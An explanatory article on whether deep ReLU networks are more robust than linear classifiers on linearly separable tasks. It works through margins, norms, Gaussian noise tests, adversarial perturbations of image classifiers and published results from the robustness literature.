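# Whether deep networks are more robust than linear models on linearly separable tasks

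## The question, and how accuracy differs from robustness

A classifier assigns labels to inputs, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks a label based on whether the total is above or below a threshold. A deep neural network chains many such sums together, with a nonlinear step after each, so it can represent much more complicated boundaries between classes. This makes it far more accurate on hard problems such as image recognition, but not on some easier problems where a linear classifier already gets almost everything right.

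Classifiers can still differ in robustness on those easier problems. In real use, inputs may be noisy, come from a source slightly unlike the training data, or be altered by someone who wants the classifier to fail. A robust classifier keeps giving correct answers under these conditions. Two classifiers can agree on every ordinary input and still differ greatly in how much disturbance they tolerate, so the question is whether a deep network is more robust than a linear model even when it cannot be more accurate.

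### Linear classifiers and ReLU networks

Treat an input as a list of d numbers, x = (x1, ..., xd), which is also a point in d-dimensional space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. With two classes, +1 and −1, a linear classifier outputs the sign of

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds the d weights, w·x stands for w1x1 + ... + wdxd, and b is a constant known as the bias. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. In two dimensions it is a straight line, in three a plane, and in general a flat surface called a hyperplane.

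Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers h, computes Wh + b for a table of weights W and a list of biases b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network uses σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, write the network as h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), then hₗ = σ(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ) for each later layer, with no σ on the last. Depth is the number of layers, width is the number of units in a layer, and size is the number of nonzero weights.

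Without the function σ, a network would be a linear classifier, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ multiplies out to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the same is true for any number of layers. With σ, the network is linear within any region of input space where the same units are positive, but it bends where a unit switches on or off, so its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles. A ReLU network can also reproduce a linear function exactly, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). Every hyperplane is therefore a possible boundary for a network of modest width, and the most robust network is at least as robust as the most robust linear classifier. This doesn't determine which boundary a real network will learn.

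Training determines where the boundary lies. The usual method starts from random weights and measures a loss, a number that is large when the outputs on the training examples are wrong. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction and repeats. The standard loss has no explicit term for the distance between the boundary and the data.

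### The distance from a point to the boundary

There are two standard ways to measure the size of a change δ to an input. The l2 norm is its ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ1² + ... + δd²). The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 gives an l-infinity norm of only 0.1 but an l2 norm of 2.8.

For a linear classifier, the smallest change that reaches the boundary has an exact formula. Adding δ to x brings the point to the boundary when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, that is, when w·δ = −f(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so any such δ must have length at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A change pointing straight along w, namely δ = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂², attains this minimum. The distance is therefore

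|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula along with its l-infinity counterpart, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest l-infinity change that reaches the decision boundary moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the input closer to the boundary. When a rule spreads its weight over many coordinates, ‖w‖₁ can be up to √d times as large as ‖w‖₂, so the boundary can be far from the data in the l2 norm but close to it in the l-infinity norm.

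A classifier's robustness radius at x is the length of the smallest change to x that flips its answer. The margin is the smallest robustness radius over the correctly classified data. A single point unusually close to the boundary can determine the margin, so some authors prefer an average. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define robustness as the mean distance to the boundary over all the data.

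### Why a perfect fit to the training set proves little

Two classes are linearly separable when some hyperplane divides them without error. For a training set, this means that a hyperplane divides the finitely many examples collected. For a distribution, the source from which examples are drawn, the condition is stronger, because a single linear classifier must have zero error on everything the source can produce, apart from events of probability zero. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) uses the distributional sense and adds a stricter one. It calls a distribution linearly r-separable if some linear classifier stays correct when any example is changed by up to r.

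Linear separability of a training set can be uninformative, because some sets are separable however their points are labeled. Suppose there are n points in d dimensions, with n ≤ d + 1. A hyperplane separates the classes if w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every point xᵢ, where yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. This gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning here that no alignment among them makes the equations conflict, a solution exists for every choice of labels, including random ones.

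The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out what happens with more points. Write C(n, N) for the number of ways to label n points that a linear rule with N adjustable weights can reproduce, where N = d + 1 once the bias counts as a weight. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one point at a time. If some separating hyperplane for the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so that labelling of the old points yields two labellings of the enlarged set. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one weight, so the labellings that yield two number C(n, N − 1), and

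C(n + 1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N − 1).

Unrolling this from C(1, N) = 2 gives C(n, N) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients "n − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1]. When n ≤ N the sum covers every term and the total is 2ⁿ, which is all possible labellings. For four points in the plane it is 14 out of 16. When n = 2N it is exactly half. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, accordingly put the capacity of a linear rule at two random patterns per weight. For images of 784 pixels in general position, a hyperplane can fit any labelling of 785 images, and half of all labellings of 1,570. (Real images fall somewhat short of this, since a pixel that is black in every image adds no usable dimension.)

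Cover also asked what such a fit implies about a new point. The new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training set put it in different classes. With n ≤ d training points in general position, every new point in general position is ambiguous, whatever the labels. This result assumes nothing about structure in the data, and Cover explicitly set aside two things that help in practice, namely that examples of a class tend to bunch together and that training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between classes. Even so, the claim that a task is linearly separable needs support from inputs not used in training, or from many more examples than weights.

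### Four kinds of accuracy

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, sets out side by side the error rates for ordinary, noisy and attacked inputs. Turned round into accuracies, with accuracy under a changed source added, they are:

- Standard accuracy: the probability that the classifier labels an unaltered input x correctly.
- Noise accuracy: the probability that it labels x + Δ correctly, where Δ is random noise of a stated size.
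- Worst-case accuracy, also called adversarial or robust accuracy: the probability that it labels x + Δ correctly for every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Accuracy under distribution shift: the probability that it labels x correctly when x comes from a different distribution than the training data did.

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because Δ = 0 is among the permitted changes. It also cannot exceed noise accuracy, provided the noise stays within the same limit ε. An input counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and has a robustness radius above ε at that input. Both conditions matter because, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

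To find a linear classifier's worst-case accuracy, one uses the distance formula to count the correctly labelled points that lie farther than ε from the hyperplane. Computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is in general NP-hard (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024) and becomes infeasible in practice as networks grow, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds instead. An attack that finds harmful changes gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound can come from the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then no change shorter than |f(x)| / L can flip the sign of f at x. For a linear f, the constant is ‖w‖₂ and the bound is the exact distance to the hyperplane. For a network, the bound may be far too low, so the network can be more robust than anyone can prove.

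Distribution shift has no bound ε on the change to each input. A new camera or a different hospital, for example, can change many inputs together in a way that a small ball around each input doesn't describe. A model that resists adversarial attacks may not be robust to distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of data with a spurious correlation, where a feature is correlated with the label in training but may not be later. It finds that the relation between the two kinds of robustness depends heavily on how well the features separate the classes.

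### Two perfect rules with different margins

In a task with only two possible inputs, (1, 0.1) with label +1 and (−1, −0.1) with label −1, the rules sign(x1) and sign(x2) both label every input correctly. Both have 100 percent standard accuracy, so further testing on unaltered inputs cannot distinguish them.

The distance formula distinguishes the two classifiers. For sign(x1), the weights are (1, 0), and both points lie at distance 1 from the boundary. For sign(x2), the weights are (0, 1), and the distance is 0.1. Lowering the second coordinate of the positive point from 0.1 to −0.05 doesn't change the output of sign(x1), but it makes sign(x2) wrong. The same change can occur as a distribution shift. If a new sensor reads the second coordinate 0.15 too low on every input, sign(x2) mislabels every positive input.

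A slightly tilted rule, the sign of x1 + 0.1x2, does a little better still in the l2 norm, with a margin of √1.01, or about 1.005. That is half the distance between the two points. No classifier can do better, because if both points had a larger robustness radius, the midpoint between them would need both labels. In the l-infinity norm, the tilted rule has a margin of only 0.92, and plain sign(x1) is optimal with a margin of 1. The best rule therefore depends on the norm, but a hyperplane achieves the optimum in both. A deep network with a margin of 1 on this task would be ten times as robust as sign(x2), but a linear model with better weights could match it, so the gain would not require depth.

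### One reliable feature against many weak ones

The two rules above have equal accuracy, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example in which the more robust rule is less accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x1, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each of these d features alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it very well, because averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √d without changing the mean.

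Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The average of the weak features has the same sign as y about 99.9 percent of the time, so a rule that predicts y from that sign is about 99.9 percent accurate. Suppose an attacker can then shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, which is tiny compared with the natural spread of 1. The attacker can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which reduces the rule's accuracy to about 0.1 percent. The rule sign(x1) is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack, and this holds for any ε below 1.

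On this distribution, no classifier can have both near-perfect standard accuracy and high robustness once ε ≥ 2η. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has worst-case accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on clean inputs is right at most 19 percent of the time under attack.

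The reason is visible in inputs where the reliable feature, x1, is +1 but the weak features have the pattern typical of the negative class. Without an attacker, these inputs come from the 5 percent of negative examples whose reliable feature is wrong. With an attacker, the 95 percent of positive examples whose reliable feature is right look the same. The classifier must give identical inputs the same answer, so each percentage point of clean error it accepts here adds at most 19 points of accuracy under attack.

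This example, which often comes up in discussions of deep networks, does not support the idea that depth improves robustness. The accurate rule and the robust one are both linear, but the accurate rule spreads its weight over many weak features while the robust one puts it on a single strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues also show how to get from the first to the second using a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. With η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99 percent standard accuracy and under 1 percent worst-case accuracy. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss on inputs changed within the allowed limit to make that loss as large as possible, gives standard and worst-case accuracy of p. The upper bound holds for any classifier, including a deep network.

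Experiments with linear classifiers on the MNIST handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were weakly correlated with the label. Training only on the better-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier without adversarial training, though its standard accuracy was lower.

### Real classes are often well separated

The construction may not carry over to real data. Its two classes overlap because the tails of normal distributions reach everywhere, so the distribution is only almost linearly separable. The attack is also large enough to turn the typical weak features of one class into those of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image datasets have these properties. For four datasets, they computed the smallest l-infinity distance between any two images with different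 labels and compared it with the attack sizes that researchers normally use.

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap, test to training | Half the training gap, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
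| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In all four datasets, the classes are far enough apart that an attack of the usual size can't move an image even halfway to the nearest image of another class.

If two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays so when inputs are moved by less than r. Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing one. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the negative class minus its distance to the positive class, all divided by 2r. The classifier outputs the sign of f. At a positive point, the distance to the negative class is at least 2r and the distance to the positive class is zero, so f is at least 1. Moving x by a length d changes each distance by at most d, so f changes by at most d/r. If d is less than r, f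 stays positive. Data separated in this way therefore doesn't require a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and rarer images from the same source might lie closer together. More importantly for the comparison with linear models, classes that are 2r apart may not be linearly separable. For example, two concentric rings can be far apart, but no straight line separates them. The boundary in the proof consists of the points equally distant from the two classes, and it can curve as much as needed to separate them.

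More recent theory treats the case where classes do meet. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, place no limit on the shape of the boundary and compare the most attack-resistant classifier with the one that has the lowest ordinary error. They prove that the two boundaries lie within a constant times √ε of each other, or a constant times ε if the lowest-error boundary is smooth enough. This is closeness in space and not a count of correct labels, and it assumes data that fill the space smoothly, which the all-or-nothing first feature of the 2018 construction does not do. The two results are compatible. (Morris and colleagues describe the earlier one as a result about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers every classifier.)

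Training methods have not yet achieved what these existence proofs show is possible. In the 2020 experiments of Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 93.8 percent standard accuracy and 0 percent under attack. Their most robust adversarially trained network, before they added further regularisation, had 84.5 percent standard accuracy and 48.6 percent under attack. Its accuracy under attack was almost 43 points higher on the training images than on new ones, which suggests poor generalisation more than a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task itself. The loss of standard accuracy has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image models published up to 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points of standard accuracy, depending on the benchmark.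 About half of the comparisons used only a similar architecture, and exact matches alone gave a loss of 4 to 14 points. All of these results concern deep networks on tasks too hard for a linear model, so they show how much accuracy is lost with current training methods, but don't compare linear models with deep ones.

A robust classifier can be harder to learn than an accurate one, even when a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study linearly r-separable distributions in d dimensions whose margin is wide relative to their overall spread. Choosing the hyperplane with the largest margin on n training examples gives an expected standard error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension. But they show that for any method of learning a linear classifier, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected worst-case error at radius r is at least of order d/n.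 In 1,000 dimensions, learning a robust classifier can therefore take hundreds of times as many examples. This dependence on dimension disappears when the classes are separated by comfortably more than r requires, because the examples nearest the gap no longer have to determine the hyperplane so exactly.

### Existence, training and measurement

Comparing deep and linear models therefore raises three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

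No classifier can have a margin larger than half the gap between the classes. A network, however deep or wide, can therefore improve on the best hyperplane's margin by at most the difference between that margin and half the gap. For the two points above, this difference is zero, so no nonlinear boundary has a larger margin than the best hyperplane.

Even if such a boundary exists, training may not find it. A network that can represent the better boundary can also represent every hyperplane, including fragile ones, and on a separable task many hyperplanes fit the training data equally well.

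If training finds a more robust solution, standard accuracy won't show the difference, since both models are near 100 percent. Tests with noise, adversarial attacks and distribution shifts might each give a different answer. The comparison also needs a good linear model, because almost any network will look robust next to a poor one such as sign(x2).

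## Random noise tests compared with worst-case tests

Adding random noise to the test inputs is the simplest way to compare the robustness of two classifiers, since it needs no attack algorithm. For a linear classifier, a short calculation predicts the result and shows how a classifier can do well under heavy noise and still be easy to attack.

### The error of a linear rule under Gaussian noise

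Take a positive input x that the rule labels correctly, so f(x) = w·x + b is above zero. Add noise Δ whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The output becomes f(x) + w·Δ. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so w·Δ has mean 0 and standard deviation s‖w‖₂. The label flips when w·Δ falls below −f(x), which is f(x) / (s‖w‖₂) standard deviations below the mean. Since f(x) / ‖w‖₂ is the distance m from x to the hyperplane,

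probability of a flip = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. By symmetry, the formula also holds for negative inputs. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in it.

In the two-point example, sign(x1) has a margin of 1 and sign(x2) a margin of 0.1. The formula gives these error rates at three noise levels:

| Noise per coordinate, s | Error of sign(x1) | Error of sign(x2) |
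|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 5 | 42% | 49% |

Both rules classify every unaltered input correctly, but they clearly differ at s = 0.5. At s = 5 both are close to guessing, so a tester who tried only that level might conclude that they are equally fragile.

For a single input and flat boundaries, noise error and l2 distance always rank classifiers in the same order. Over a whole dataset they may not, because noise accuracy is an average, while the margin depends only on the input closest to the boundary. Suppose one linear rule has 1,000 inputs at distance 1, and another has 999 at distance 3 and one at distance 0.01. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 1, the first rule's error is 16 percent and the second's is 0.2 percent, but the first rule's margin is 100 times as large.

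### The √d gap

The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that each average s², so its length is about s√d. With s = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that is 2.8. But the noise moves the input towards the hyperplane only by w·Δ / ‖w‖₂, which has standard deviation s, or 0.1, in any number of dimensions. Nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the classification. An attacker can make the entire change perpendicular to the boundary, so random noise has to be longer than the shortest successful attack by a factor of order √d to change the classification.

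Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2015. They considered the greatest noise length at which at most a fraction ε of uniformly random directions flip the label. For any ε below 1/12, the average of this length over the data is between √d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε) times the average distance to the boundary. For ε = 1 percent, these limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The Gaussian formula gives a more exact figure of 0.43√d, because Φ(−2.33) is 1 percent and 1/2.33 is 0.43.

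Their experiments agree closely with that figure. They trained linear, quadratic and cubic support vector machines to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, after scaling every image to length 1. The quadratic and cubic machines have curved boundaries. For each machine, they searched for the shortest change that flips the label and the length of random noise that flips it 1 percent of the time.

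| Task | Model | Test error | Average attack length | Average noise length | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Digits | Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Digits | Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Photographs | Linear | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Photographs | Quadratic | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Photographs | Cubic | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

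For a flat boundary, the ratio 0.43√d is 12 for the 784 pixels of a digit image and 24 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The linear digit classifier withstood random noise with about the same norm as the image, while a worst-case change with one twelfth of that norm, hardly visible to a person, was enough to change its answer.

On the digits, the classifiers with curved boundaries were two to three times as robust as the linear one to both attacks and noise. This doesn't settle the question for separable tasks, because the linear classifier misclassified 4.8 percent of its training images and the curved ones misclassified none. Even among these small models, the more flexible ones weren't always more robust. On the photographs, the quadratic classifier was more accurate than the linear one but slightly less robust to both attacks and noise.

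### Networks with locally flat boundaries

The √d argument depends only on the part of the boundary that the noise can reach, so it also holds for a network whose boundary is nearly flat there. Let r be the distance from the input to the boundary, and suppose the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R. Noise long enough to cross the boundary travels about r√d sideways. Over a sideways distance t, a sphere departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R), which is dr²/(2R) when t = r√d. This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2, so for a given r the boundary must be flatter in higher dimensions.

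In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a theorem with a condition of this form. They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst change only within a random k-dimensional subspace, the set of all combinations of k random directions. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. If k is 1 percent of d, this factor is only 10, so an almost entirely random disturbance can still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

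The 2016 theorem assumes a smooth boundary, which excludes ReLU networks because their boundaries have corners. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, replaced smoothness with a weaker condition. Within about the length of the noise from the input, the boundary must lie between two parallel hyperplanes at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the input. The bounds for linear classifiers then hold with extra factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Franceschi et al. fitted one constant on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then used it to predict how much noise VGG-19, a 19-layer image network from 2014, would tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were accurate for every type of noise they tried.

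The size of the gap depends on the norm. For noise drawn uniformly from all changes with an l-infinity norm up to some limit, Franceschi and colleagues show that the factor is of order ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ instead of √d. This ratio is close to √d when a rule spreads its weight over many coordinates, but it is 1 for a rule such as sign(x1), which uses only one. If every coordinate of the noise stays within ±a, sign(x1) makes no errors until a exceeds 1, which is also the size of the smallest successful attack. Sparse and spread-out rules would therefore compare quite differently under this noise than under an l-infinity attack.

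### Small changes to many inputs at once

An early explanation of why attacks succeed relied on the same arithmetic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who may change every input coordinate by up to ε. The most damaging change to a linear rule is η = ε sign(w), or its opposite, which moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight. Then

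w·(x + η) = w·x + ε‖w‖₁.

If the average absolute weight is a, then ‖w‖₁ = ad, so the worst-case shift in the output, ε‖w‖₁, grows in proportion to the number of coordinates d, although no coordinate changes by more than ε. Random changes of +ε or −ε to every coordinate mostly cancel and produce a shift with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, which can be smaller than the worst-case shift by a factor of up to √d.

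Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts w·x + b into a probability, on MNIST 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the unaltered images, but 99 percent when they changed every pixel's value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). People can still read the altered digits easily.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models. Units such as ReLUs are linear over wide ranges, which makes training easier. When the task was to classify all ten digits, the same kind of attack raised the error of a linear classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a maxout network, which is piecewise linear like a ReLU network, to 89.4 percent. The network had little or no advantage in this comparison, and its worst-case error may have been higher because the attack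 takes only one gradient step.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, criticized the explanation as incomplete because it doesn't reliably predict which datasets are vulnerable or how large the attacks must be. They also noted that attacks on linear MNIST classifiers are visible and look roughly like the difference between the average images of the two classes, whereas attacks on a deep ImageNet network look like meaningless fine-grained texture. Part of the visible distortion comes from the choice of norm. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) repeats the test on 3s and 7s with a change along w itself and gets nearly the same error with less total distortion. The formula holds for any linear rule, but it can't show by itself that a particular network fails for the same reason.

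### Predicting attacks from noise errors

If a boundary is flat, a noise test is enough to measure its distance from the input. Solving the flip formula for that distance gives m = −sΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model with 1 percent error under noise of standard deviation s = 0.1, whose boundary must be 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance.

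They then checked whether deep networks follow the same line. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1 percent error and searched for the nearest misclassified point. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell near the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, 0.1 percent of noisy copies at s = 0.08 received a particular wrong label. The formula predicted that the nearest point with that label would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack on the same image succeeded at 0.024, so the rate of a rare error towards one class doesn't show how near the other classes are.

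Adversarially trained networks deviated most from the line, with decision boundaries farther from the inputs than their error rates in noise implied. In an extreme case, adversarial training made an MNIST network more robust to small attacks without improving its accuracy in noise.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy inputs can typically be from an error. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an input, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest misclassified point is at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A linear model's flat boundary attains this maximum, so no deep network can do better at the same noise error. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the limit.

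The theorem does not cover the distance from the clean input to the nearest error, which can be far larger for a curved boundary than for a flat one. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere inside a sphere centred on the clean input and wrong outside it. With d = 784 and s = 0.1, the noise has a length close to 2.8, so a sphere of radius 2.96 gives about 1 percent noise error. The nearest error is 2.96 away, compared with 0.23 for a flat boundary with the same noise error. Both classifiers get the same score on a noise test at this level, although one is almost 13 times as robust. So if depth produces a boundary that curves around the data, random noise tests may not reveal the benefit.

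Noise tests also miss weaknesses that attacks can exploit. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and trained a convolutional network on each. The typical network was 95.8 percent accurate on new images, yet small attacks succeeded on 90 percent of them. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random changes, each no longer than a set multiple of the attack's length. At least one draw changed the network's prediction for only 0.17 percent of the vulnerable images at twice the attack's length, 2.6 percent at five times, and 41 percent at ten times.

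For an input at a fixed distance from a flat boundary, the chance that random noise of a given length flips the label provably shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, so random sampling soon becomes an impractical way to find a weak point. But the networks were less stable than this model implies. If the boundary were flat and the attack had been the shortest possible, noise ten times as long as the attack would flip a CIFAR-10 image less than once in 50 million draws, so 2,000 draws would almost never succeed. Either shorter attacks existed or the boundary bends towards the images in places. Treating the boundary as locally flat describes the typical case well, but not the rare events that matter most for safety.

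### Training on noisy inputs

Random noise seldom points in a harmful direction, so training on it does little to protect a network against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digit images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Without noise, error under attack was 89.4 percent. It was 86.2 percent when the training noise moved each pixel up or down by exactly 0.25, and 90.4 percent when the size of the change also varied. Training on attacked images reduced the error to 17.9 percent. Sutton and colleagues found that even large training noise hardly reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy considerably.

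Ford and colleagues reported more favourable results for noise training, which moved the boundary away from the images on average, though less than adversarial training did. However, one network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of s = 0.15 had 99.9 percent accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5 percent on noisy test images. Robustness to noise may therefore not carry over to new data, and robustness to attacks often does not either. Robustness to noise may also not carry over to other disturbances, since both noise training and adversarial training made networks worse at recognising images with severe fog or low contrast.

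Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, 2026) worked out what a network learns when its training images are almost entirely noise. They replaced each training pixel by a random value with probability p, left the labels correct, and tested on clean images. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and the results are averages over 100 noisy training sets at each noise level. With 80 percent of pixels replaced, the networks classified about 70 percent or more of the clean images correctly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), compared with 10 percent for guessing.

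Their theory concerns very wide networks, whose output for a new image is a weighted sum over the training labels. The weights depend on how similar the training images are to the new image and to one another. When p is near 1, the training images are almost interchangeable, and only a faint trace of the original picture distinguishes them. To a first approximation, the output responds in proportion to that trace. Adding up the traces within a class leaves the class average, because the noise largely cancels. The network therefore picks the class i with the largest value of

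x·(μᵢ − μ),

where μᵢ is the average clean training image of class i and μ is the average of all of them. This is a nearest-class-mean rule, also called a centroid rule. It is linear in x, and with two classes its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the line between the two averages. The result holds for any depth and for many activation functions and types of noise.

Experiments on networks with layers of 2,048 units matched the theory when p was above about 0.9, but at lower noise the networks began to depart from the linear rule. In the main experiment, the small networks' accuracy on clean images equalled that of the centroid rule near p = 0.9 and rose as p fell. The researchers computed the centroid rule from clean images, so its accuracy didn't change with p, and the networks' lead over it grew as the noise fell. This suggests that added layers contribute essentially nothing under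 the heaviest training noise and help only when the noise is lower. But the centroid rule isn't the best linear rule, so these results don't show that the networks would beat a linear classifier trained and tuned on the same noisy images.

### A noise measure applied to five datasets

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, added noise only at test time. They scaled it to each numerical feature, so a noise level of 0.5 means half of that feature's standard deviation. At each level they repeated the test many times, took the 95th percentile of the error, and divided it by the error without noise. They used squared error for the two datasets with numerical targets and a similar score based on predicted probabilities for the other three.

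| Dataset | Size | Units in hidden layers | Noise level at which error doubles | Place in the authors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rates | 31 | 64, 32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 31 | 64, 32 | 0.07 | 2 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 32, 16 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 237 | 16, 8 | above 1 | 4 |
| MNIST | 1,000 test images | 512, 256, 128 | 0.15 | 5 |

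The last two columns conflict. On cancer death rates, the error doubles at the lowest noise level of any dataset and reaches almost 18 times its starting value at a level of 0.41, yet the ranking puts this dataset first. The ranking rescales every error curve to run from 0 to 1, so it reflects how early a curve rises towards its own maximum, regardless of how high that maximum is. Doubling is also an uneven standard, because a model that starts with very little error reaches it sooner. The two top-ranked datasets have only 31 rows each, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on their training data. The tests used one architecture per dataset and no linear model, so the results compare datasets and can't show whether a deep network handles noise better than a linear one.

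### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair test, both the linear baseline and the network are carefully tuned. Tuning should include the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and settings should be chosen using separate validation data with the same kind of noise.

Both models must also receive noise in the same units. In the two-point example, x1 has a standard deviation of 1 and x2 has one of 0.1. Noise of 0.5 in every coordinate gives the two rules errors of 2.3 and 42 percent. If a tester scales the noise to half of each feature's standard deviation, x2 receives noise of only 0.05, and both rules have an error of 2.3 percent. Either scaling can be appropriate, but if the noise comes from a sensor, the test should use its real size in each coordinate. A comparison that standardises only one model's inputs can produce a difference unrelated to depth.

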